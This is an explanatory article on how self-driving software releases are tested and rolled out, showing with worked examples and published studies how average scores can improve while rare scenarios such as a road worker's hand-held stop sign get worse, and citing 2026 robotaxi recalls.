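# Can a driving model improve in simulation and get worse on the road? Sampling bias in tests and early rollouts

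## How a new driving release is tested before the public gets it

A driving model is the learned software that decides how an automated vehicle moves. Waymo uses one in driverless taxis, and Tesla sells one as a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Both companies keep replacing this software, and each version that goes out to vehicles is called a release. Before every vehicle gets a release, the company tests it on recorded drives, in simulation, in test cars and in a small first group of vehicles. At each step, someone decides whether to continue based on a score, usually an average.

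Suppose a new release brakes more smoothly on every street. Passengers are more comfortable, drivers behind have more time to react, and nearly every score goes up. But when a road worker holds up a stop sign while a lorry backs out of a building site, the new release misreads the sign and drives past it once in 50 encounters, compared with once in 200 for the old release. Most cars go weeks without encountering such a sign. Can this release pass its tests and reach the public as an improvement, and if so, is driving on the whole safer or more dangerous?

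### Categories, weights and averages

The trouble with the worker's sign is a regression, meaning that a later release does worse at something an earlier one did well. (This is different from "regression to the mean" in statistics.) Hand-held stop signs are a scenario category, a group of driving situations that testers count together, like unprotected left turns. Testers choose how narrow to make each category, and a broad one such as "roadworks" would hide results for the sign among those for cones and closed lanes. The sign is also an edge case, a situation rare enough that any one vehicle seldom encounters it, though a large fleet may encounter it every day.

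Each category has an exposure weight, its share of the driving, which can differ between a test and the road, or between two groups of drivers. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier of safety evidence for European approval, sorts the company's 2025 North American mileage by type of road. Highways made up 63% of the miles with FSD on, compared with 46% of the miles driven manually in Teslas with active safety features. For small local roads, the shares were 4% and 11%. The weights also change over time. Highways made up 68% of FSD miles in 2024, and Tesla attributes the drop to version 13, which came out at the end of that year.

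An aggregate metric is one number that averages performance over many situations or miles. An aggregate failure rate is the average of the rates in each category, weighted by each category's share of exposure. Tesla recorded 0.40 minor collisions per million FSD miles on highways, 0.58 on arterial roads, 1.03 on urban collector roads and 1.45 on local roads. Weighted by where FSD drove, these rates average 0.60 per million miles. Weighted by the manual drivers' mix of roads, they average 0.74, although FSD drives no worse on any type of road.

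### From driving logs to simulated streets

Training starts from driving logs, which are recordings of sensors, road users and vehicle motion from real drives. The dominant method is behaviour cloning, in which engineers give the model a moment from a log and adjust it until its output comes close to what the human driver did next. The sample consists of the driving that the company recorded and chose to keep. According to Teslarati, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, said the fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving a day, from which data pipelines pick the most valuable clips. Waymo relied heavily on manual driving in the past and now has far more driverless mileage. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), evaluation software called the Critic flags poor driving in those miles, and improved versions of the same events become training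 data.

During behaviour cloning, a model is scored on the gap between its output and the recorded driving, and the development team decides when it is worth testing further. A small gap is weaker evidence of good driving on the road than it may seem. The survey *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* points out that the model learns from separate moments, but on the road each of its actions changes the situation it faces next. Waymo therefore adds reinforcement learning, in which the model drives in simulation and receives rewards or penalties for its actions.

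An open-loop test uses recorded drives. The model plans a path through a logged scene, and the tester compares it with the path the human drove. The recording plays on unchanged, whatever the model plans. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens this to "stepping into a video replay". In the public benchmark nuPlan, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), the scoring measures how far the planned path strays from the human's, on average and at its end point, and how far the heading is off. The sample is 1,282 hours of driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. It excludes night driving and heavy rain, which would have harmed the automatic labelling, so even a perfect score doesn't show how well the model plans in those conditions.

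Open-loop tests cost little and are easy to repeat. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that these tests cannot measure whether a model recovers from its own mistakes. A safe plan can also score poorly because the log holds only the path one driver took.

In closed-loop simulation, the model drives a simulated car. Each plan moves the car and changes the scene, and the model then plans again from the new position. Results can differ from those of open-loop tests because small errors compound once the car follows the model's plan. The simulation often starts from a real event. Waymo (2026) showed a simulated drive that first follows a recorded encounter with a wrong-way vehicle, then continues with camera and lidar (laser-ranging) images from a generative model.

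The drivers, cyclists and pedestrians around the tested car are simulated traffic agents. The simplest ones replay their movements from the log and don't react to the tested car, even if it brakes where the original car did not. Reactive agents respond to what the tested car does. In nuPlan, the reactive cars keep to the centre of their lane and adjust their speed to the traffic ahead. Pedestrians and cyclists still replay the log because Karnchanachari and colleagues considered their behaviour too hard to model.

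nuPlan scores each closed-loop scenario with a weighted average of the time margin to a collision (weight 5), progress along the route (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). It multiplies that average by zero, or in some cases by a half, if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives against traffic or fails to make progress. The final score is the plain mean over all scenarios. Smoother braking could raise the comfort score in every scenario. Driving past the road worker's stop sign would not lower the score unless the car came close to hitting someone, because none of the eight metrics checks whether the car obeys signals.

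*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it approves a release. For one, testers simulate conflicts that other road users start and compare the outcome with a reference standard, such as a model of an unimpaired human driver whose eyes are on the conflict. They score each scenario as better than, equal to or worse than the standard. Each group of scenarios must reach a minimum score, so a gain in one scenario can offset a loss in another from the same group. Another criterion is the predicted collision rate per million miles at each level of severity, based on real and simulated events. Waymo compares this rate with those of earlier releases to check for regressions. For traffic rules it prioritizes, it also tracks events per mile or the success rate per encounter. A per-encounter rate could reveal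 the problem with the worker's sign, but only if someone had listed the sign as something to track.

### Test drivers, the first fleet, everyone

Staff can use closed courses to stage situations that would be too dangerous to try on public streets. Tesla published 16 videos of such tests, and Teslarati quoted Elluswamy as saying that the tests were based on real events from the customer fleet. He said track testing was one of more than ten validation methods.

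Test drivers also take the software onto public roads, ready to intervene. The traffic is real, but the company picks the places and the routes. Tesla reports that its engineering fleet drove more than 793,000 miles in eight European countries. It logged over 230,000 encounters with traffic lights, roundabouts, crosswalks and the like on fixed routes in six cities, and scored each as a pass or a failure. The pass rate was 98.9% for roundabouts and 99.9% for yielding to cyclists. Waymo (2022) describes a similar stage in San Francisco, where the company evaluated its vehicle, software and operations while working towards removing the specialist from the car.

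In tests with a person in the car, the main measure is the number of critical disengagements, human takeovers that someone judges necessary for safety. Drivers also take over when the car hesitates or picks the wrong lane, so the count depends on who decides which takeovers were critical.

The release next goes to the early rollout fleet, which is the vehicles, places and users that receive it before everyone else. Tesla has expanded this fleet in waves. Version 12 went first to the engineering test team in 2023, then to employees, then to customers, according to Electrek. The employee wave included more than 15,000 privately owned cars, Teslarati reported, citing the tracking service Teslascope. Early users are not a random sample of a company's customers if the company picks them for careful driving. In 2022, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that if the employee rollout of an earlier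 version succeeded, the next group might be testers with a driving safety score of 95 or higher, according to InsideEVs.

Tesla ran v15, its newest major version, in its own robotaxis for months before releasing it to customers, according to techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View*. It announced the customer rollout on 21 November 2026. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) reports that Elluswamy referred to a "first wave of customers" and Musk promised wide release in December. At that point, independent trackers had seen v15 only on Model Ys with recent hardware in the United States. techAU expected the wider release to follow if no issues appeared, which leaves open what counts as an issue and who decides.

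Waymo has published more about who approves a release. Each evaluation method has an owner, who reports on the new release. A steering committee of senior leaders turns the reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves the release or holds it back. The board also sets how fast the release spreads through the fleet, how many miles the fleet may drive and how those miles are divided among cities. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), safety-relevant software updates get the same analysis as the company's first driverless launch. The numerical targets are not public. No criterion formally outranks the others, though Favarò and colleagues say that a single event can block a deployment and has done so.

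Regulators authorise types of service, while the Safety Board chooses between one release and the next. In a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, for example, Waymo listed the commission's authorisations for passenger service with a driver aboard and without one.

Once everyone has the release, the sample is all the driving the public does with it. Waymo's field-safety staff watch for new sources of risk and can have some or all of the service suspended.

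### Takeovers and crashes

Tesla and Waymo learn different things from the road. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system on the scale set by SAE, the engineering standards body. The software steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and intervene when necessary. Waymo's taxis are Level 4 and have no human in the car to take over.

When a driver supervises the software, many of its mistakes end with the driver taking over. The company gets plenty of takeovers to count, but it can't see what would have happened without them. If the driver brakes before the car reaches the worker's sign, nobody learns whether the software was about to stop. The remaining crashes reflect how the driver and the software performed together. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was active at any time in the five seconds before impact, so a last-moment takeover doesn't exclude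 the crash.

A driverless car has no safety driver to correct its mistakes. The evidence of them comes instead from crashes, police citations and stoppages, including what Waymo calls strandings, where staff have to fetch the vehicle. These events are rarer than takeovers and leave less doubt about what the software did. But a car that passes the worker's sign without hitting anyone may not appear in any of those records. The mistake is then discovered only if the Critic, a passenger or a bystander flags it.

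Critical takeovers should not be compared directly with liability incidents, because a takeover marks a crash that might have happened rather than an incident that did. The Standard's *Tesla shares surge as Musk promises wide FSD v15 rollout next month* lists roughly 1,000 to 1,400 miles between critical takeovers for Tesla's v14, from crowdsourced data, alongside one liability incident per 2.3 million miles for Waymo. Even a single company's measure can be unclear. Tesla says v15 improved its "critical intervention rate" 25-fold, but has not said how it defines such an intervention or what baseline it used.

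### Three claims to keep apart

Someone who says the smooth-braking release "got worse" could mean that it got worse in one category, such as stopping when a road worker holds up a stop sign. This claim is about how often the car stops in those encounters, regardless of how common they are. To check it, a tester needs enough encounters of similar difficulty under both releases.

The claim could also be that the true overall rate got worse, meaning failures per mile across all the driving the public will do, with each category weighted by its actual share of that driving. Nobody observes that rate directly, so tests and early fleets estimate it from samples, and the answer depends on which failures count and how severe they are. The overall rate can improve while one category gets worse, if smoother braking prevents more harm than the missed signs cause. It can also get worse when no category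 has, if the release leads people to use it on harder roads.

A different complaint is that the test failed to show the loss. This needs separate evidence that performance got worse, either in the category or overall. The test may have included too few of the signs or had no metric for them, or the average score may have hidden the failures it recorded. A company may also find the regression, weigh it against the gains and ship the release anyway. In that case the test worked, and the dispute is about the company's decision.

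## How an average can improve while rare cases get worse

The smooth-braking release improves ordinary driving and does worse at a road worker's stop sign. Whether it fails more often overall depends on how much of the driving involves such signs. Give each scenario category an exposure weight *w* and a failure rate *r*, in failures per million miles driven in that category. Then:

overall failure rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

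A failure can be a collision, a missed sign or anything else the tester counts. The weights add up to 1. If the mix of driving stays the same, a new release changes the total failure rate by the sum of each category's weight times the change in its rate. The total improves if every category improves, whatever the weights, but if some improve and others get worse, whether it goes up or down depends on the weights.

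### Better in the test, worse on the road

Suppose all driving is either ordinary or rare. The new release cuts failures from 10 to 8 per million miles in ordinary driving but raises them from 100 to 250 in rare situations. Rare situations make up 2% of the miles on the road but only 0.5% of the miles in the company's test.

| | Rare share | Old release | New release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
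| Road | 2% | 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 100 = 11.80 | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 250 = 12.84 | 9% worse |
| Test | 0.5% | 0.995 × 10 + 0.005 × 100 = 10.45 | 0.995 × 8 + 0.005 × 250 = 9.21 | 12% better |

Each release has the same failure rates in both rows. Per million miles on the road, the new release has 1.96 fewer failures in ordinary driving and 3 more in rare situations. In the test, it has 1.99 fewer in ordinary driving and only 0.75 more in rare situations.

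The two effects cancel when 2 × (1 − *w*) = 150 × *w*, where *w* is the share of test miles that are rare, so *w* is 2/152, or about 1.3%. Any test with a smaller rare share will tend to favour the new release. Driving more test miles in the same mix only makes the company more confident of the wrong answer. A breakdown by category could reveal the rise from 100 to 250 if the test includes enough rare miles to measure it.

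In a milder case, failures in rare situations rise only to 150 per million miles. The road total then falls from 11.80 to 10.84, an improvement of 8%, and the test total falls by 17%. The test correctly shows an improvement, and a company could truthfully announce a safer release, even though the failure rate in rare situations is 50% higher. With rare situations making up 2% of road miles, their failure rate could rise to 198 per million miles before the road total got worse.

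Dividing driving into two categories is a simplification. On real roads, the rare 2% would be a heavy tail of very many situations, each accounting for a tiny share of the miles, and nobody knows those shares exactly.

### How this differs from Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, one group does better than another in every category but worse overall, because the two groups have a different mix of categories. Suppose a company runs its old release on all roads, where rare situations make up 2% of the miles, and its new release only on easier roads, where they make up 0.5%. The new release is slightly worse in both categories, with 10.5 failures per million miles in ordinary driving instead of 10, and 110 in rare situations instead of 100. Its overall rate is still lower, at 11.0 failures per million miles compared with 11.8.

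A change in the mix of categories can also move an average by itself, as it did with Tesla's collision figures. Applying the same weights to both releases corrects for this. That doesn't help in the running example, because both releases are already tested on the same mix. The company has to find weights that match how often each category occurs on the road, or look at the categories separately.

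### Negative flips

Testers can also compare two releases without sorting cases into categories, by running both on the same cases and counting those that the old release got right and the new one gets wrong. Machine-learning researchers call these negative flips and call the opposite changes positive flips. The change in the number of correct cases equals the positive flips minus the negative flips, so a small change in average accuracy can come from a few flips or from thousands that nearly cancel out.

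The usual negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test cases. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues, 2023) measured it for software that sorts commands to a virtual assistant. The researchers increased the training set from 1,000 to 1,500 examples of the same kind, a very mild update. Accuracy rose from 81.8% to 83.4%, yet 3.3% of the test commands went from right to wrong, so about 4.9% must have gone from wrong to right. The researchers point out that users notice at once when a familiar command stops working, but notice better average accuracy only over time.

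Other updates produced more flips. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) replaced the language model Llama 1 with Llama 2 and fine-tuned both for a multiple-choice test of everyday inference. Accuracy rose only from 72.74% to 72.91%, while 10.27% of the answers flipped from right to wrong. They found more of these flips when the gain in accuracy was small. Replacing Phi 1 with Phi 1.5 more than doubled accuracy on the same test, and only 2.47% of the answers flipped from right to wrong, partly because a weak old model has few right answers to lose.

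A model can improve on average and still get many cases wrong that the old version got right. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026) updated an image classifier to a larger network and trained it on twice as many classes. The error rate on the original classes fell from 25.55% to 22.32%, but 6.14% of all images in those classes went from right to wrong. If the two models' errors had been unrelated, that figure would have been about 16.6%, so the new model kept much of what the old one could do.

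In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared a Qwen2.5 language model with its Qwen3 successor on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points, but the new model got wrong 365 of the 1,245 questions the old one had answered correctly. Sheng and Lu divide by the old model's right answers, which gives a regression rate of 29.3%, while dividing by all 3,000 questions would give 12.2%. On grade-school maths, the same update lost only 2.6% of the earlier right answers.

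Some of these flips are probably noise. A model that guesses between two options can guess right one time and wrong the next. Sheng and Lu found that flips on multiple-choice tests were concentrated among answers in which the old model had little confidence, though this pattern was weaker in maths and programming. Flips scattered across borderline cases are also less worrying than flips clustered in one kind of situation, as they would be if the model had regressed in a scenario category.

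*DriveAnchor* (2026) tested a planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, on 21,082 closed-loop cases before and after a round of reward-based training. After training, the planner passed 969 cases that it had failed before and failed 754 that it had passed, so the pass rate rose by about one percentage point. Passes increased by 161 in the category for nudging around obstacles but fell by 30 in a category labelled "Other", which had 3,290 cases. If results changed as often there as elsewhere, about 270 of those cases would have switched between pass and fail, so a net loss of 30 could be chance. The loss is still a reason for caution, because one would expect rare situations to fall under "Other" when they have no category of their own.

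### Why training makes such trades

A driving model is usually one large neural network that uses many of the same parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) in very different situations. Training it to brake more smoothly might make it react less to things that appear only briefly in the camera images, including a hand-held stop sign that turns away as the worker moves.

Training also uses a weighted average, because it reduces the average error over all the training examples, and each category's weight is its share of those examples. Each training step changes the parameters in a way that compromises between the categories. If ordinary driving and roadworks need similar changes, both improve. If they need opposing changes, the step usually favours the more common category. When roadworks make up 0.5% of the examples, ordinary driving has 199 times as much weight. Even a slight conflict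 then makes the step increase errors at roadworks, provided that, before weighting, ordinary driving's push against the change needed at roadworks is more than 1/199 as strong as the roadworks examples' push towards it.

Ricci and colleagues describe a related problem in image classifiers. As a model learns more classes, the margin between the right class and the runner-up shrinks, and features that help with a new class can interfere with an old one. In one of their illustrations, adding dogs interfered with recognising cats.

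The obvious response is to show the model more of the hard cases. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened when researchers at Waymo tried this. They cut more than 14,000 hours of driving logs into ten-second segments, and estimated from a random sample that the Waymo car was the only moving road user in about half of them. They then trained a second model to predict how likely a segment was to produce a collision or near miss in simulation, and used its scores to sort the segments into ten equal groups by difficulty.

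A planner trained only on the hardest tenth of the data collided in 1.23% of simulated test segments, compared with 1.50% for one trained on a random tenth. Its overall failure rate, which also counted leaving the road or the route, was 3.10% compared with 3.28%, a difference about the size of the statistical error. But on the easier segments it did the same or worse, especially at staying on the road and on the route, because the easiest situations had become too rare in its training data.

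The planner with the lowest overall failure rate, 2.92%, was trained on an even mix of segments at first and then on a gradually increasing share of hard ones. Another planner, trained only on the easiest tenth, collided most often by far, in 4.15% of segments. It was also the best at following the route, so a company that tested only route-following would have picked it.

Tesla seems to have run into the same trade-off two years later. According to autoevolution, the first builds of FSD 12.4 did not get past internal testing, and version 12.4.2 reached the first customers on 30 June 2024. Musk wrote the next day that it needed far fewer interventions but drove less smoothly. He said part of the problem was "too much training on interventions and not enough on normal driving". His explanation fits the Waymo results, though it is not a measurement. This case is the reverse of the running example,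 because common driving got worse as hard cases improved. Jerky driving shows up on every trip, so Tesla's employees could notice it quickly, while a regression at hand-held stop signs could go unnoticed for much longer.

The order of training also matters. If engineers update a model on new situations without retraining it on old ones, it can lose earlier skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *ContinualDrive* (2026) tests this by updating driving planners on one group of scenarios after another. The updates lowered closed-loop scores on groups that the planner had not yet trained on. Even after the planner trained on a group, its score on that group stayed below the starting level in 21 of 24 runs when the surrounding traffic replayed a log, and in all 24 when the traffic reacted.

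Replay, which mixes earlier examples into each update, made the drops in score smaller. After ordinary fine-tuning, one planner's score fell on 39 scenarios and rose on 7, and every change was larger than 0.05. With replay, it fell on 32 and rose on 7, but only 8 of the falls and 4 of the rises exceeded 0.05.

Developers build some newer driving models from a general model trained on images and text, hoping its broad knowledge will help in unusual situations. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) reports that fine-tuning such models on driving data erodes some of that knowledge, and links the loss to one driving model missing obstacles. Fine-tuning meant to improve ordinary driving can therefore make a model worse at handling rare cases.

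Forgetting sometimes lowers the average score. *MindDrive* (2025) found that two rounds of reinforcement learning worked best. Training for longer reduced the driving score from 78.04 to 73.69 and the success rate from 55% to 45%, which the paper attributed to forgetting. An ordinary test catches a loss of that size, but a loss is harder to detect when gains elsewhere are large enough to offset it.

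Some negative flips can be avoided without losing the improvement, however. Schumann and colleagues averaged the parameters of their old model with those of a new one trained from it. Accuracy was 83.4%, the same as with plain retraining, but negative flips fell from 3.3% to 1.4%, so more than half of them were not needed to reach that accuracy. The models classified short commands, though, and such a simple fix may not work for a driving model.

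### 24 better, 16 tied, 4 worse

Published driving scores rarely include enough detail to show which situations a model got worse in. *TrajWAM* (2026) gives more detail than most. Fang, Kezierbieke and colleagues took one driving model and continued its training in several ways. One version learned only to plan, while another also learned to predict how the scene would look if the car followed a given path. They tested both in Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 44 types of scenario. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction.

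On 120 routes, the version that also learned prediction averaged 88.45, compared with 82.90 for the planning-only version. It did better in 24 scenario types, tied in 16 and did worse in 4, which the paper doesn't name.

The test had far too few drives of each type to establish those four losses. Each type had only two or three routes, and the team trained each version twice, so a type's result comes from four to six drives per version, and one collision can change it. The ties are just as uncertain. A model that fails on 10% of drives of some type will still complete six independent drives without a failure 53% of the time. Even the overall gain in routes completed without a serious infraction, 4.17 percentage points, has a 95% interval from −0.83 to 9.17, which includes zero. The gain in the average driving score is much firmer, with an interval from 3.62 to 7.50.

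The choice of weights can also change which model wins on the same benchmark. On the full set of 220 routes, TrajWAM succeeded on 75.45% and another model, DeepSight, on 71.36%. Bench2Drive also groups the routes into five abilities, such as merging and overtaking. With equal weight for each ability, DeepSight is slightly ahead, at 70.20% to 69.92%. DeepSight's largest lead is in emergency braking, where it succeeded on 47 of 60 routes (78%) and TrajWAM on 39 (65%). TrajWAM's figure comes from a single run, so some of the gap may be luck. Neither set of weights comes from real traffic. Bench2Drive has five routes for every scenario type, however common or rare that type is on the road.

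### Does a better total justify a worse category?

Suppose a company has measured everything correctly and is in the milder case, where total failures fall but failures in a rare category rise. If its fleet drives 10 million miles a week, the new release means about 20 fewer failures a week in ordinary driving and 10 more in rare situations. The argument for releasing it is that holding it back means ten more failures a week overall, and the people in those crashes matter as much as anyone else.

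A count of failures can't show which release does less harm without data on severity, because a scrape in a car park and a collision with a road worker each count as one. To account for severity, the company can multiply each term in the formula by the average harm per failure in that category. In the milder case, the new release loses its advantage once a rare failure does about twice as much harm as an ordinary one. But in the original example, where the road total rose by 9%, the new release would still reduce total harm if rare failures were less than about two-thirds as harmful as ordinary ones.

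Severity weights still don't account for who gets hurt. Smoother braking mainly helps passengers and the drivers behind them, while the missed sign endangers the person holding it, who never chose to use the software. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that reducing net harm is only the starting point. His essay compares robotaxis with human drivers rather than one release with the next, but the same reasoning applies to both comparisons.

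Koopman imagines that all cars in the United States become autonomous and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone killed is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He expects the public would not accept this, despite the 30,000 lives saved, and thinks they would have good reason. He calls such patterns risk hot spots and considers them especially serious when they shift risk onto vulnerable people.

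Koopman also rejects a weighted total that counts a child's or a pedestrian's death more heavily. He asks how many red lights a car may run in return for preventing one passenger's death, and argues that any weighted total lets safety gains for one group offset added risk to another. He would instead require a system to meet every one of several limits, so that a large margin on one can't make up for missing another. These include doing no more harm overall than comparable human drivers, avoiding any substantial increase in risk to an identifiable group of road users, and following the rules of the road except where a reasonable person would break them.

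Koopman accepts these limits even if they mean saving fewer lives, and writes that acceptance will start with saving "potentially not-quite-as-many lives" while meeting the other constraints. Someone who cares only about the total will find the extra deaths a decisive objection. Much of Koopman's case is also a prediction about what the public will tolerate, which doesn't settle whether the trade is right. His child-in-the-crosswalk example is persuasive partly because it is so extreme, and it gives little guidance on a release that prevents twenty ordinary failures and causes ten rare ones.

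With software updates, though, the company can usually keep the old version on the road while it retrains the new one, and the results from Schumann and colleagues suggest that some losses can be removed without giving up the gain. Each week of delay then means ten extra failures, which may be acceptable if the rare failures are severe or harm people outside the car. A ban on any decline in any category would be much harder to defend, because with 44 small categories, a few will look worse by chance in almost every release.

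## How rare events add up, and how many miles it takes to see one get worse

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of road hazard, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet any particular kind about once in 1,000 years. But together the 1,000 kinds come up about once every 10,000 miles, so that driver would meet some hazard about once a year. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would meet about 400 hazards a week.

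Testers who drive a million miles can expect about 100 encounters, covering only about 95 of the 1,000 kinds. A new release could get worse at all the other 905 without anyone having a chance to notice. Most of the 95 will come up just once, which is not enough to show whether the new release handles them better or worse.

Combinations of ordinary things can easily produce a list of 1,000 hazards. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, a car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any serious training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but it may have very few examples of a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole.

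The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. If a street scene can have 50 ordinary features, each present 1% of the time and independently of the others, there are 19,600 possible sets of three. Any given set is present in only one moment in a million, but about 1.4% of all moments contain at least three of the features. Most of these combinations are harmless, and real features are not independent, but the example shows how a car can often be in a situation it has hardly ever met.

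### Light tails and heavy tails

A distribution of events has a heavy tail if very many rare kinds of event together make up a large share of the total, and a light tail if a limited number of kinds make up nearly all of it. Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary worlds. In both, a self-driving car meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles, and a company drives a billion test miles and fixes every surprise it meets.

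| | Light tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between encounters with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds met in a billion test miles | Practically all, about 10 times each | About 1%, nearly all of them once |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | Very many, if the fixes work | 1.01 million |

The company encounters about 1,000 surprises whether the tail is light or heavy, so its test reports would look much the same at first. With a light tail, the same problems keep coming back, and fixing them removes most of the risk. With a heavy tail, nearly every surprise is new, and a thousand fixes make the car only 1% safer. Halving the rate of surprises would take about 69 billion test miles, and halving it again another 69 billion.

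In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman concluded that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving, finding failures and fixing them. He wanted cars to also detect when they are in an unfamiliar situation and stay safe while uncertain.

The argument depends on how many surprises each fix removes. Suppose the 100,000 surprises belong to 1,000 families of 100, and fixing one surprise fixes its whole family. A billion test miles would then turn up about 63% of the families, and the distance between surprises would rise to 2.7 million miles, compared with 1.01 million if each fix removed only one surprise. Koopman accepted in 2018 that generalising from observed data to whole classes of unusual situations would help, but his more recent essay warns that training on a known edge case doesn't always fix even that case. He also speculates that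 driving models trained end to end, from sensor data to driving actions, are harder to correct once they have learned something bad.

Koopman's example also assumes that a fix breaks nothing else. If retraining raises the rate of the remaining surprises by an average of 1%, it cancels the benefit of the billion-mile programme. The company could not notice this directly, because it has never encountered those surprises.

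Nobody has measured how heavy the tail is on real roads. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his slides. It would also be hard to settle by counting, because the answer depends on how narrowly each kind of situation is defined.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), argue that the essential problem is that dangerous situations are rare and vary in many ways, such as the weather, the road layout and what other people do. They call this the curse of rarity, and they consider the shape of the tail less important. Their view is more compatible with Koopman's than it might seem. A tester checking whether a release got worse at one kind of hazard needs to know how rare that hazard is, but not the shape of the tail. The shape affects how much of the total risk lies in hazards too rare to check.

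Rarity also makes training harder. Each training step averages over a small random batch of examples. If a critical kind of example is very rare, most batches contain none, and the average is just noise from ordinary driving.

Liu and Feng put a number on this. They compare two ways to estimate the change a model needs. One averages over all the examples, and the other counts only the critical ones and treats the rest as zero. If ordinary examples cancel out on average, both give the right answer in the long run. But the variance of the estimate from all the examples, which measures its noise, is at least 10ʳ times as large, where *r* is the rarity:

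*r* = −log₁₀(share of examples that are critical)

When critical examples make up one in a million, *r* is 6 and the variance is at least a million times as large. Examples that are ten times as rare make the variance ten times as large. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential, which is true only because they define rarity on a logarithmic scale.

The proof assumes that ordinary examples add nothing on average and that the size of an example's effect doesn't depend on whether it is critical. Liu and Feng note that the second assumption is most plausible early in training. For a driving model, the first seems most plausible late in training, once the model has learned ordinary driving and the effects of those examples mostly cancel out. The two may therefore never hold at the same time in a real driving model, so the exact factor may never apply. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption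 has to hold strictly, and the basic difficulty doesn't depend on the exact factor.

They also point out that the problem gets worse as cars improve, because a safer car has fewer dangerous moments to learn from. They write that standard methods for rebalancing training data can handle common classes up to about 1,000 times as frequent as rare ones, but in safety-critical perception the ratio often exceeds a million. Training only on critical examples would reduce the noise, but someone first has to define and find them. This training can also make ordinary driving worse, as it did for the Waymo planner trained only on the hardest tenth of its data.

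### Less than 0.03% of driving

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the few published estimates of how rare such situations are. The Waymo team built a public dataset of 4,021 short driving segments of unusual situations, and estimated that they make up less than 0.03% of daily driving.

To get that figure, they searched 6,391,012 miles of recent driving logs using hand-written rules and an AI model that can interpret images. The search covered 11 categories, including construction zones, special vehicles, and debris such as furniture or animals on the road, and selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then removed what they thought was ordinary and kept about 30%. That left 0.032% of the miles searched, or about one mile in 3,100.

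This is the combined share of driving for all the categories, not a failure rate. It depends partly on what the reviewers considered unusual. The search would also have missed any strange situation that matched no rule, so the true share could be higher.

A share this small can still affect the total number of failures. In the running example, the new release prevents two failures per million miles of ordinary driving. If rare situations made up 0.032% of the miles, one extra failure for every 160 miles of those situations would cancel the gain. A random batch of 1,000 training examples drawn from this mix of driving would contain no rare situations about 73% of the time. But a fleet that drives 50 million miles in three months covers about 16,000 miles of them, so a company has plenty of unusual driving to study if it can find it.

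### The recalls of 2026

American companies that find a safety defect in their vehicles must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. When a robotaxi company recalls its cars, it usually updates their software or restricts where they may drive. The 2026 recalls show types of scenario that robotaxis handled badly.

In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because of how they handled flooded roads. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car had come to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit on 20 April. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. As a temporary remedy, Waymo kept its vehicles off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding.

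The June recall concerned freeway construction zones and covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo described 13 events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo reported in the amended filing, which NHTSA received in July, that all its driverless vehicles had the corrected software by 29 June.

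Zoox, another robotaxi company, recalled 105 vehicles in July because its software might not respond properly to heavy smoke. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes a single event, in which an empty car entered a fire scene hidden by smoke, braked hard and tried to steer away. Zoox looked for similar events and found none.

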